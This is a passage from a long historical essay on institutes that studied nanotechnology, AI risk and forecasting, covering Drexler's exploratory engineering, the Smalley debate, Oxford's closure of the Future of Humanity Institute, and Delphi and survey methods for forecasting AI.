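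Around the same time, many other organisations began to work on AI governance, and the institute changed focus again. In 2022 and 2023 its annual workshop brought together cryptographers, computer security specialists and AI safety researchers. In 2023 it also ran a workshop in Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute on whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. Anders Sandberg, who had co-written a roadmap for the idea in 2008, chaired the meeting. The organisers wanted to know whether emulation could make AI safer, because a copied human mind might begin with human motives. As forecasters came to expect AGI sooner, staff also considered reviving the workshops on coordination.

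### How the Foresight Institute chooses its subjects

Around 2023, the institute's staff explained how they choose subjects to work on. They start with issues they consider important, then weigh the attention each already gets against what the institute's own community could add. This favors subjects that few others are working on and where the institute knows people who can contribute.

The rule fits what the institute had done over the previous few years. In 2017 few groups were studying how countries and companies might race to build AGI, so even a small workshop could be useful. A few years later many groups were, and one more meeting would have added less. But security specialists and AI safety researchers still seldom met, and the institute, which had known cryptographers for decades, could help bring them together. By the same reasoning, most of its fellowships, prizes and workshops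 still went to molecular nanotechnology, which remained neglected and which its community knew better than almost anyone.

But a subject may be neglected for a good reason, for example because capable people looked at it and decided that it led nowhere, as many chemists did with assemblers. A rule that favors neglected subjects will then keep an institute working on those that experts have abandoned. The Future of Humanity Institute used a similar rule, but added a condition that helps prevent this. In 2016 it said that a question should be critically important and unduly neglected, and that its researchers should have some idea of how to find an answer. The Foresight Institute's version has no separate test of whether progress is possible.

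The second half of the rule has a different weakness, in that what a community can add depends on who belongs to it, and people joined this one because of earlier choices. An institute full of cryptographers will tend to find that AI safety needs cryptography. That may be a good use of their talents, but someone judging the institute might ask an outsider whether cryptography would rank near the top of a list of priorities made from scratch.

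The rule also doesn't account for funding. The institute had very little income in 2015, when Elon Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research through a different nonprofit. Donors who cared about AI had more to give than donors who cared about assemblers. Nothing in the institute's published account suggests that staff turned to AI for this reason, and small workshops were unlikely to bring in much money, but the dates alone don't rule it out.

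### The Singularity Institute, which set out to build AI

The Singularity Institute took its name from the singularity, a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people would make the future impossible to predict. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's timeline, Yudkowsky, Atkins and Stoeckel founded the institute to bring smarter-than-human AI closer. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and most of the institute's research moved to that problem, which researchers now call alignment.

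The change was more gradual than the timeline suggests. In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that humanity might get no second chance if the first such AI had the wrong goals, but he still hoped to build such an AI. From 2005 to 2007 he and a few colleagues worked on the mathematics of a safe general intelligence. They published almost none of it, partly because they feared that others would use it to build an unsafe one. Some accounts date the institute's turn to risk to 2005, when it moved to Silicon Valley. Accounts may differ on the date because Yudkowsky became worried first and only gradually gave up on building the AI.

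Since then the institute has kept its subject but changed its methods several times. From 2006 it organised a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on mathematical problems. In 2017, after seeing the investment and progress in AI, its leaders began to think that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added a more practical research programme. By 2020 they doubted that any of their research would succeed in time. After ChatGPT made AI a public topic, they moved much of their effort to communication in 2023 and started work on governance in 2024. MIRI, which wanted to speed up AI development in 2000, now argues that all of it should stop until researchers have solved alignment.

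Few institutes have changed their views so completely. It probably helped that this one was small and depended on a few donors who agreed with its founder. Founders who answer to a university, a client or a legislature are seldom as free to change their institute's views.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about superintelligence and existential risk for years before he had an institute. Like Yudkowsky, he was on the Extropians mailing list, where people who hoped to improve the human body and mind through technology discussed AI, nanotechnology and life extension. In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford money for research on the future, and Bostrom got enough of it to pay a few people for three years.

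The Future of Humanity Institute's freedom to choose what it studied depended on its funders. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, writes in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its first major project was a European Union study of human enhancement. The staff produced what the grant required and spent the rest of their time on questions that interested them. Later, the insurer Amlin supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016, and researchers studied the risk that insurers relying on the same few models could all make the same mistake. Sandberg calls this work useful but "not a natural fit".

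Existential risk was among these interests from the beginning. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky spoke. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing, because controlling a machine that could improve itself proved a much deeper problem than he had expected. Eventually it replaced the rest of the book, and Bostrom published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

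By about 2010, the staff had decided that human enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than AI or catastrophic risks. They held their first conference on AI in January 2011, while an early draft of Bostrom's book was circulating. They hired two AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Drexler also joined in 2011 and later wrote an influential report arguing that advanced AI might consist of many separate services with no goals of their own.

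The large grants came after this decision. Most of the institute's money before 2016 came from the school that Martin had funded. The school's new grant in 2011 was for long-range technological change in general, so it allowed work on AI but did not require it. The sums grew after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The institute's programme on AI governance began in 2017, grew into its largest team, and became independent in 2021.

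Sandberg compares the institute's general method to a greenhouse. Researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress on it was possible, attracted others to it, and let it go once it could survive elsewhere. AI was a great success by this standard, except that the institute never really let it go.

### Why Oxford closed it

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a farewell statement on its website, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Sandberg describes "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that staff once counted 308 emails sent to get one small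 grant into their account, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Oxford has said very little. When the journalist Tom Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied only with the short statement it had already issued: "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". In the statement, Oxford also acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field and said it expected others at the university to continue the research. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, according to Bostrom, the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

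In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had not contributed to the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze came more than two years before the email became public.

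Some people who had worked at the institute thought it was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough's examples of what annoyed the faculty are mostly small, such as staff using the wrong email program, or leaving the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Sandberg concedes that "we did not invest enough in university politics".

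Nearly all the detail comes from the institute's side, so an outsider can't judge how reasonable the faculty was. But both sides agree that the faculty's administration could not cope with an institute that had grown larger than the faculty itself. The subject of AI doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the Global Priorities Institute, which studied some of the same large questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted the institute in the same faculty. A founder could reasonably conclude that a university will tolerate an unusual subject more easily than unusual ways of working.

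### The Future of Life Institute

The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014. Its opening event, at MIT, was a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology in general. A geneticist, a synthetic biologist, an economist and a physicist joined Tallinn on stage. The institute's scope included nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change.

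AI became the Future of Life Institute's main focus within a year of its founding. Its first conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, brought AI researchers together with people worried about the technology and produced an open letter that thousands later signed. Elon Musk then donated $10 million, which the institute used to award about $7 million to 37 projects on AI safety. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute received $1.8 million of that, roughly a quarter. Every major conference the Future of Life Institute has held since has been about AI.

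The founders had several reasons to concentrate on AI. *Superintelligence* had come out a few months after they started, and Tallinn already visited its author's institute occasionally. Musk had publicly praised the book. Once he had paid for a grants programme on AI safety, the institute had staff, applicants and a reputation in that field and nothing comparable in the others. When an institute plans to cover several technologies, its first large gift will probably determine which one it concentrates on.

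The institute has continued some work on its other subjects. In 2017 it gave its first yearly award to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped prevent a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis, and it organised scientists' support for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. But its best-known campaigns have all concerned AI, from a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

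### Institutes founded to forecast AI

The older institutes had mostly argued about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. A group of new organisations specialised in the practical question of how soon it would come, which those arguments had left open.

AI Impacts came first, in the mid-2010s. Ough traces it to work that Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others began at the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI was funding it by 2015. Its researchers looked for cases where a technology had suddenly jumped ahead of its trend, and compared the computing power of machines with that of brains. They also ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median dates for two similar milestones were 69 years apart.

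Epoch AI followed in 2022. Jaime Sevilla and collaborators had been collecting figures on how much computing power and data developers used to train AI models, and they turned this work into a permanent organisation. The Forecasting Research Institute, also founded in 2022, came out of research on forecasting. Its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had spent decades measuring how well people predict politics and world events. The institute studies AI along with nuclear war, pandemics and forecasting methods.

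Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier worked at AI Impacts, started the AI Futures Project after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. He resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly when AGI came close. The founders of most of these organisations chose AI as their subject before setting them up, so they could hire for it from the start and did not have to find new roles for specialists in other fields, such as protein chemistry or moral philosophy. They will also find it harder to switch subjects if too many other groups take up AI.

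### Progress in AI, or a small network?

Several institutes began working on AI before the field's progress was widely visible, so that progress probably did not draw them to it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute turned to AI between 2009 and 2011. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, first drew wide attention in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. Sandberg recalls that in the Future of Humanity Institute's early days, most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as advancing quickly.

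These early arrivals relied on an argument about what was at stake. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people ever needed to make. If that was right, AI could matter more than any other technology even if it was fifty years away and showed no progress. But the argument doesn't explain why these people acted on it when they did, since it had been public since 1965 and for decades hardly anybody founded an institute because of it.

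The institutes' connections explain much of why they came to work on AI. Drexler showed a draft of *Engines of Creation* to the economist Robin Hanson in 1984. From 1991 Hanson and many of the same Californian circle were on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and the investor Peter Thiel also posted. Peterson and Bostrom became advisers to the Singularity Institute in 2004, and Thiel gave it $100,000 in 2006. That year the Future of Humanity Institute helped start a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. The blog led to LessWrong, a forum where many people first encountered the arguments about AI. By 2023 Drexler had worked for the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sandberg had chaired a workshop for the Foresight Institute.

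McCray's work partly supports this explanation. In an article on Californian technologists, McCray (2012) groups promoters of AI with promoters of space colonies, life extension and nanotechnology, and connects them with earlier builders of large technological systems. These interests overlapped long before anyone called AI an emergency. His account of the visioneer, who protects a community as well as an idea, also fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom rather well. But *The Visioneers* focuses on O'Neill and Drexler, and it was published before AI safety received most of its funding. McCray did not set out to explain why AI came to dominate the other interests.

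Progress in AI is the better explanation for that. The Future of Life Institute's grants, the Foresight Institute's AGI workshops, MIRI's change of plan in 2017 and nearly all the specialised forecasters came after deep learning had begun to work. So did most large donors. The network supplied people who were ready to take the money and knew what they wanted to study.

Organisations outside the network also took up AI once progress was obvious. Governments began publishing national AI strategies in 2017, and they had little need of a 1990s mailing list to learn about a technology that companies in their own countries were selling. RAND also seems to have come to AI independently, but this is less clear because Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. If AI would have attracted official attention in roughly 2017 even without the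 network, the network put the Singularity Institute about seventeen years ahead of that date and the Future of Humanity Institute about six.

This comparison is biased because it looks for common origins only among institutes that ended up working on AI. People with the same background often worked on other things. In 1987 the L5 Society merged with another group to form the National Space Society, which still campaigns for settlements in space. Others from the Extropian circle stayed with life extension or cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Most of them continued their existing work even though they had heard the arguments about AI as early as anyone.

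## Assessing a technology that cannot yet be built

When Drexler and his colleagues founded the Foresight Institute, nobody could test an assembler because nobody knew how to build one. Drexler argued that assemblers were feasible by designing one on paper, a method he called exploratory engineering. Exploratory engineers design machines to find out what people with better tools could build, whereas ordinary engineers design machines they intend to build.

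Drexler usually cites the rocket as a precedent. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking skills to make a large space vehicle. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion, and they could estimate how strong and how heavy a well-made aluminium structure would be. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying this was enough to make them confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. RAND's engineers reasoned similarly in their 1946 satellite study.

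### From physical law to a design

The method uses only well-tested physics and chemistry and excludes anything that would need a new discovery. The engineer picks a design that is easy to analyse, even if another would probably perform better. The design also has wide safety margins, so that the machine would still work if its parts turned out weaker or slower than expected. If the design passes these checks, some version of the machine should be possible. The engineer makes no claim about who will build it, when, or how.

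Drexler applied the method most thoroughly in *Nanosystems* (1992). The book grew out of his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky advised. One of the book's central problems is whether a mechanical arm could place a few atoms precisely at room temperature, when heat makes everything shake.

Heat makes the tip of an arm shake, with a typical displacement of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would have a typical displacement of about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose the nearest wrong site is 0.15 nanometres away, about the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. To reach it, the tip would have to stray more than seven times its typical displacement, which would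 happen less than once in ten trillion attempts if its displacements follow a bell curve.

Those round numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Drexler designed his arm to be short and thick. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes it as 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting the base, controls and power supply. Drexler calculated that it might make as few as one error in a million billion operations.

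Such an arm would perform about a million operations a second. At that speed, one arm adding one atom per operation would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. Making it in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms, which together with their supports would weigh only two or three grams.

Drexler's full design is a factory. As Freitas and Merkle explain, small organic molecules enter at one end, and machines rather like conveyor belts join them into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms then assemble these into larger blocks. The factory has ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the last, and makes about a kilogram of product an hour. It would also weigh about a kilogram, so if it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour. It would need spare parts and some tolerance for faults, because even at one error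 in a million billion, a kilogram made atom by atom would have about fifty billion atoms out of place.

Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, checked some of the book's arithmetic. The factory would give off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a small electric heater, and Drexler had cut its speed by a factor of three as a safety margin. Rintamaki concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting but doubted several of the book's headline figures. Later research on mechanical computers like Drexler's had found more sources of friction than he allowed for, and Rintamaki could find no calculation behind the strength Drexler claimed for large components.

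### A lower bound, without a date

A successful design of this kind sets a lower bound on how good the technology could be. For example, Drexler designed his computer around sliding rods because quantum effects make tiny electronic parts harder to model, and he calculated that its switches would take about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Rintamaki points out that ordinary chips now switch much faster. This is consistent with Drexler's claim, which was only that future computers could do at least as well as his rods.

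The method can't predict when a technology will be built. Inventors knew the basic idea of an electrical relay in the 1820s, and the idea of a computer that follows a stored program appeared a few years later, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*. Engineers didn't build computers from relays until around 1940. Someone in 1840 could have shown that such a machine was possible, a century before one was built.

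In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. But he argues that its conclusions are equally consistent with technology improving at today's rate for several more centuries and with much slower progress over millennia. Writing 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, he guessed that full nanotechnology was still one to three centuries away. Drexler expected it to arrive suddenly, perhaps soon, but Hanson says Drexler gave no real argument for this beyond the speed of the finished machines.

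Development costs and people's reactions also can't be predicted from the physics. Drexler thought abundant goods would leave most people feeling they had enough, with less reason to fight. Hanson replied that most economists gave up this idea long ago, because people keep finding more things to want as they get richer. A funder reading such a study should therefore judge its social claims separately from its physics, preferably with a different expert's help.

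### Drexler and Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. Ten years later he was a leading advocate of the American government's nanotechnology programme and the best-known critic of assemblers. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his 2001 article in Scientific American, states in its subtitle that such machines will never arrive.

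Smalley had two objections. In a chemical reaction, each atom responds to perhaps ten others nearby, so he thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

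Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, and that December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three more letters. Baum (2003) introduces the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together, as enzymes do. Each molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours.

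Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, which work in water and so, he wrote, can't make anything that water would destroy. Life has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like precision without water, he would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms, rather than a liquid, would bring molecules together, and because they controlled which molecules met, they would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one combination gave the wrong product, a designer could choose another.

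In the last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but rarely the intended one, because many atoms have to move in just the right way at once. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably. He also accused Drexler of living in a "pretend world" where atoms obey a computer program.

The original fingers argument fails against Drexler's actual proposal. Experiments also count against a general claim that atoms always stick. In 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope's tip to lift single silicon atoms from a cold surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. But Smalley's final point was much better, and a few successes with silicon don't answer it. Drexler's lower bound depends on a large enough set of reliable reactions, and if those reactions don't exist, the careful calculations about arms and conveyors don't matter.

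In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious breach of physical law in *Nanosystems*, but he says that many vital components remain "black boxes". He also says the book's supporters underestimate how strongly surfaces attract each other at the nanoscale and how much heat jostles small parts. In a comment on the same page, the physicist Philip Moriarty adds that nobody had yet carried out any of the book's chemical steps in a laboratory. A 2008 study used calculations to design a set of tools for building diamond this way, but by 2024, according to Rintamaki, no published experiment had directly followed it up.

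Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Congress requested one, and the National Academy of Sciences covered the question in four pages of a longer report. As Open Philanthropy describes it, the committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but said that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". That seems fair, as does the committee's recommendation to fund experiments that would test the theory.

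### The damage from gray goo

Much of the dispute was about a danger Drexler had described in 1986, which became known as "gray goo". If tiny assemblers could copy themselves using materials around them, they might spread like bacteria and consume the living world. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed the dangers of self-copying machines in a widely read *Wired* article, and two years later Michael Crichton used a similar idea in a novel.

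Smalley believed that such talk threatened public support for nanotechnology, and the Foresight Institute thinks he attacked assemblers to protect government funding. *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a blog post from the month of the exchange, similarly charges that officials and businesses accepted Smalley's view because it was convenient, since nobody had to worry about assemblers if they were impossible. Drexler thought the dangers were a reason for the United States to do more research.

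Gray goo also hurt the institute's reputation among scientists. The Foresight Institute calls it a "major impediment" to many of them taking Drexler's proposal seriously, since they didn't want people to blame them for dangers they considered impossible. At a workshop for scientists working on nanoscale problems, Moriarty found that the vast majority knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond the gray goo myth.

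In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that nobody needed free-roaming assemblers. A factory about the size of a microwave oven would be more useful and much safer, because it would stay on a desk and depend on a supply of purified chemicals. Drexler had already designed such a factory in *Nanosystems*, so he was mainly changing what he asked people to picture. He and Phoenix still thought someone could build gray goo on purpose, but they considered other dangers more likely and more urgent. A factory that can copy itself could also make huge numbers of weapons cheaply, and Drexler suggested designing factories that could make only approved products.

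The revision came too late to repair Drexler's reputation among chemists. When he published another book in 2013, *Chemical & Engineering News* titled its review "Delusions of Grandeur".

### The 2007 roadmap

A technology roadmap sets out the steps between what engineers can do now and a goal they hope to reach. The Foresight Institute and Battelle meant their roadmap to supply the steps that Drexler's design lacked. The Waitt Family Foundation was the founding sponsor, and Sun Microsystems, Joy's company, also gave money. The Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest national laboratories hosted the working groups.

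The route came from a method that Drexler had used in the last chapter of *Nanosystems* and called "backward chaining". You begin with the goal and ask what you would need to build it, then what you would need to build that, until you reach something a laboratory can already do. A desktop factory needs machines that handle very reactive molecules where nothing else can interfere with them. Building those machines would first require simpler ones that work in liquid. Engineers could make the simpler machines from parts that assemble themselves, and chemists already knew how to design self-assembling structures from DNA and protein. The roadmap presents these steps in forward order, with policy recommendations and a review of the technologies each step would require.

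Rintamaki reports that the roadmap was never funded. The institute continued to track relevant research, and one of the scientists it identified, Leonhard Grill, won its Feynman Prize in 2011. But when Open Philanthropy looked at the field in the mid-2010s, it found no focused effort to build such factories in the federal nanotechnology programme, which had a budget of more than $1.5 billion a year. Drexler blamed disagreement over whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it, while Jones thought the science was simply very hard.

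Roadmaps have worked better in the computer chip industry, probably because companies could sell each generation of chips and use the profits to develop the next. A laboratory that makes a new DNA structure may find a use for it in medicine, but then has little reason to take the next step towards a desktop factory. Someone planning a roadmap should ask who would pay for each stage if the final goal didn't exist.

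### The same style of argument about AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the human brain as proof that a physical object can think, much as Drexler had treated living cells as proof that molecular machines can work. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time completed about two billion cycles a second. Even if researchers never understood intelligence, they might eventually copy a brain in software, known as whole brain emulation, and run the copy faster than the original. A plausible lower bound is therefore that machines could think as well as people and much faster.

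The book's warnings need more than this, because they depend on how fast an AI would improve and what it would try to do. Bostrom's equation for the speed sets the rate of improvement equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance", roughly the effort put into improving the system divided by how hard it is to improve. The equation helps organise the discussion, but nobody can measure either quantity in advance. By contrast, an engineer who wants to know how much an arm will shake can look up Boltzmann's constant and calculate the stiffness.

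Drexler used the method to challenge part of Bostrom's account in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report on AI as a collection of separate services. He observed that AI research consists of many separate tasks, which developers could automate one by one. Together the services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing new services. If this is right, superintelligent abilities do not require a single agent with its own goals.

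Bostrom and Drexler could both be right about what is possible, but neither argument settles what companies will build, which depends on what customers want and what is cheapest to develop. Critics also lack an accepted theory of intelligence that would let them find a decisive error in either design. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on Drexler's method, attributes the method's strength to "mature physics and chemistry", which are much less likely to change than softer theories. Arguments about how an AI will behave have no such foundation, so their conclusions deserve less confidence even when the reasoning is just as careful.

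Nanotechnology also appears in arguments about AI, as something a superintelligence might invent and use against people. Rintamaki found these arguments less convincing after working through the physics in Drexler's book. Better AI models of molecules will help, but Rintamaki expects that designing a machine with so many parts would still take a lot of laboratory work.

### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

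In "If and Then" (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who wrote about the distant promises of nanotechnology. They would begin with a conditional, such as "if people could enhance their brains with tiny machines", and then discuss what society must do about it. By the end, they were treating the possibility as a real and urgent problem. Nordmann also argued that people have limited ethical concern, and that concern for incredible futures leaves less for technologies already in use.

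Drexler knew how easily writers slip from "could" to "will", and the preface to *Nanosystems* includes a note on its use of tenses. But in his 2003 reply to Smalley he wrote that molecular manufacturing "will be enormously productive", and that failing to develop it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". His calculations supported "could be", and only under certain assumptions. An editor at a foresight institute could prevent many such slips by checking every "will" in a draft.

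Nordmann's claim about attention is harder to judge. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in 2008 that ethicists should work on whatever matters most rather than worry about speculation. She argued that what matters most may be an unlikely event with enormous consequences, and that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without guidance while they decide what to develop. Armin Grunwald, who headed the German parliament's technology assessment office, accepted in 2010 that speculative ethics can't tell a government what to regulate now, but thought it could clarify concepts and expose the assumptions behind visions that already influence research funding.

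Whether the ethical work can wait depends largely on how much warning people would get. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of nanotechnology was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous abilities, unless a government developed them in secret. Most of the ethical work on desktop factories can therefore probably wait, as Nordmann would advise, while a few people watch for progress. Roache's reply is stronger for AI, because AI's abilities can improve greatly in a year and new laws usually take longer.

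## Asking experts and forecasters

Institutes usually get dates and probabilities by asking people, because calculations like Drexler's can show how fast a molecular arm might work but not when anyone will build one. They can question a small panel of experts several times, send one questionnaire to thousands of researchers, or have forecasters compete and score their predictions later. The estimates depend heavily on who answers and how the organisers word the questions.

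### The Delphi method

Experts who meet in person tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most persuasive, and few like to abandon a view they have stated in public. Helmer and his colleagues at RAND designed the Delphi method to avoid these problems by keeping the experts apart. An organiser chooses a panel, sends every member the same questions, and works out the median answer and the quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. Members then see these figures without names. Anyone whose answer is far from the median gives reasons, which the organiser circulates with the next questionnaire. The process stops when the answers no longer change much, or after a set number of rounds.

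Suppose a tax authority wants to know when AI will handle most of its helpline calls without human help. Seven experts answer 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2036, 2045 and 2060. The median is 2032 and the quartiles are 2029 and 2045, a spread of 16 years. The expert who said 2060 explains that the law requires an officer to confirm any advice that binds the authority. Several of the others hadn't known this. In the second round the answers are 2029, 2030, 2031, 2034, 2036, 2040 and 2055, so the median moves to 2034 and the spread shrinks to 10 years. The authority gets a date, a measure of disagreement and a warning about the law, which may be the most useful of the three.

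*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how RAND used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, a panel returned fewer than 15 completed questionnaires per round.

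The science panel began by listing 49 breakthroughs that the world needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. Members then estimated the probability of each one arriving in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave it an even chance of having arrived. They announced a consensus on ten items and sent 17 of the rest back to the panel with a request for reasons. For the correction of hereditary defects by molecular engineering, the median year moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the spread narrowed from 51 years to 20. For the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, the median went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded that item along the way, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from better reasons and how much from a clearer question.

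The automation panel's median forecasts for the 1970s included machines that translated languages with correct grammar, and enough automation of office work to displace a quarter of the workforce. The panel expected automatic decision-making by managers to be widespread by 1979. Almost every member thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. When members rated ten remedies, they put retraining and new kinds of jobs near the top and laws to protect service jobs at the bottom.

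Gordon and Helmer first asked the panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added that "understand" meant only being able to respond to printed questions, and the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The experts now agreed much more closely, but on a narrower claim. They were also wrong, since no computer could do this in 1990 or in the two decades after.

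RAND's own short retrospective on the study is fairly favorable. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the predictions that came true, and control of gravity among the misses. But a predicted event can happen decades later than forecast. The panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and their median forecast for world population in 2000 was 5.1 billion, about a billion too low.

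On a typical question, the final spread was five-eighths of the original, as in the tax example. Gordon and Helmer did not treat this as proof of accuracy, and they admitted that feedback exerts a mild, anonymous social pressure. The final numbers would look the same whether people moved towards the median because they had heard a good argument or because they did not want to stand out.

A more useful result is that the number of years between the quartiles of the forecast dates was, on average, about equal to the number of years until the event. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years away, the quartiles fell around 1988 and 2024. This gives a rough check on other panels. If experts date an event thirty years ahead and half of them agree to within five years, they may all have relied on the same source.

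Gordon and Helmer published a long list of their own mistakes. Panel membership changed, perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous, and members answered questions outside their fields. They also regretted not pressing dissenters harder for their reasons, because a lone dissenter may be right. They suggested that members rate their own competence on each question.

One of their panelists objected that a forecast can change the event it describes, which makes an honest answer impossible. They answered mathematically. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is x. A forecast is consistent if f(x) = x. Suppose that alarming forecasts make governments act, so that f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. Announcing 60 percent would then lower the true probability to 30 percent, making the forecast wrong. Announcing 40 percent would leave the probability at 40 percent.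 A self-defeating forecast therefore has exactly one consistent value, though in practice a forecaster would have to guess how governments will react.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences to learn what the profession as a whole thinks, which a Delphi panel of fifteen can't show. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 from six conferences and journals, roughly 15 percent of those invited.

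A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found that they were similar for most. This makes bias from factors like seniority less of a concern, but it doesn't rule out that researchers with strong feelings about the future of AI were more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

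The organisers defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent at 2060 in the 2022 survey and at 2047 in the 2023 survey.

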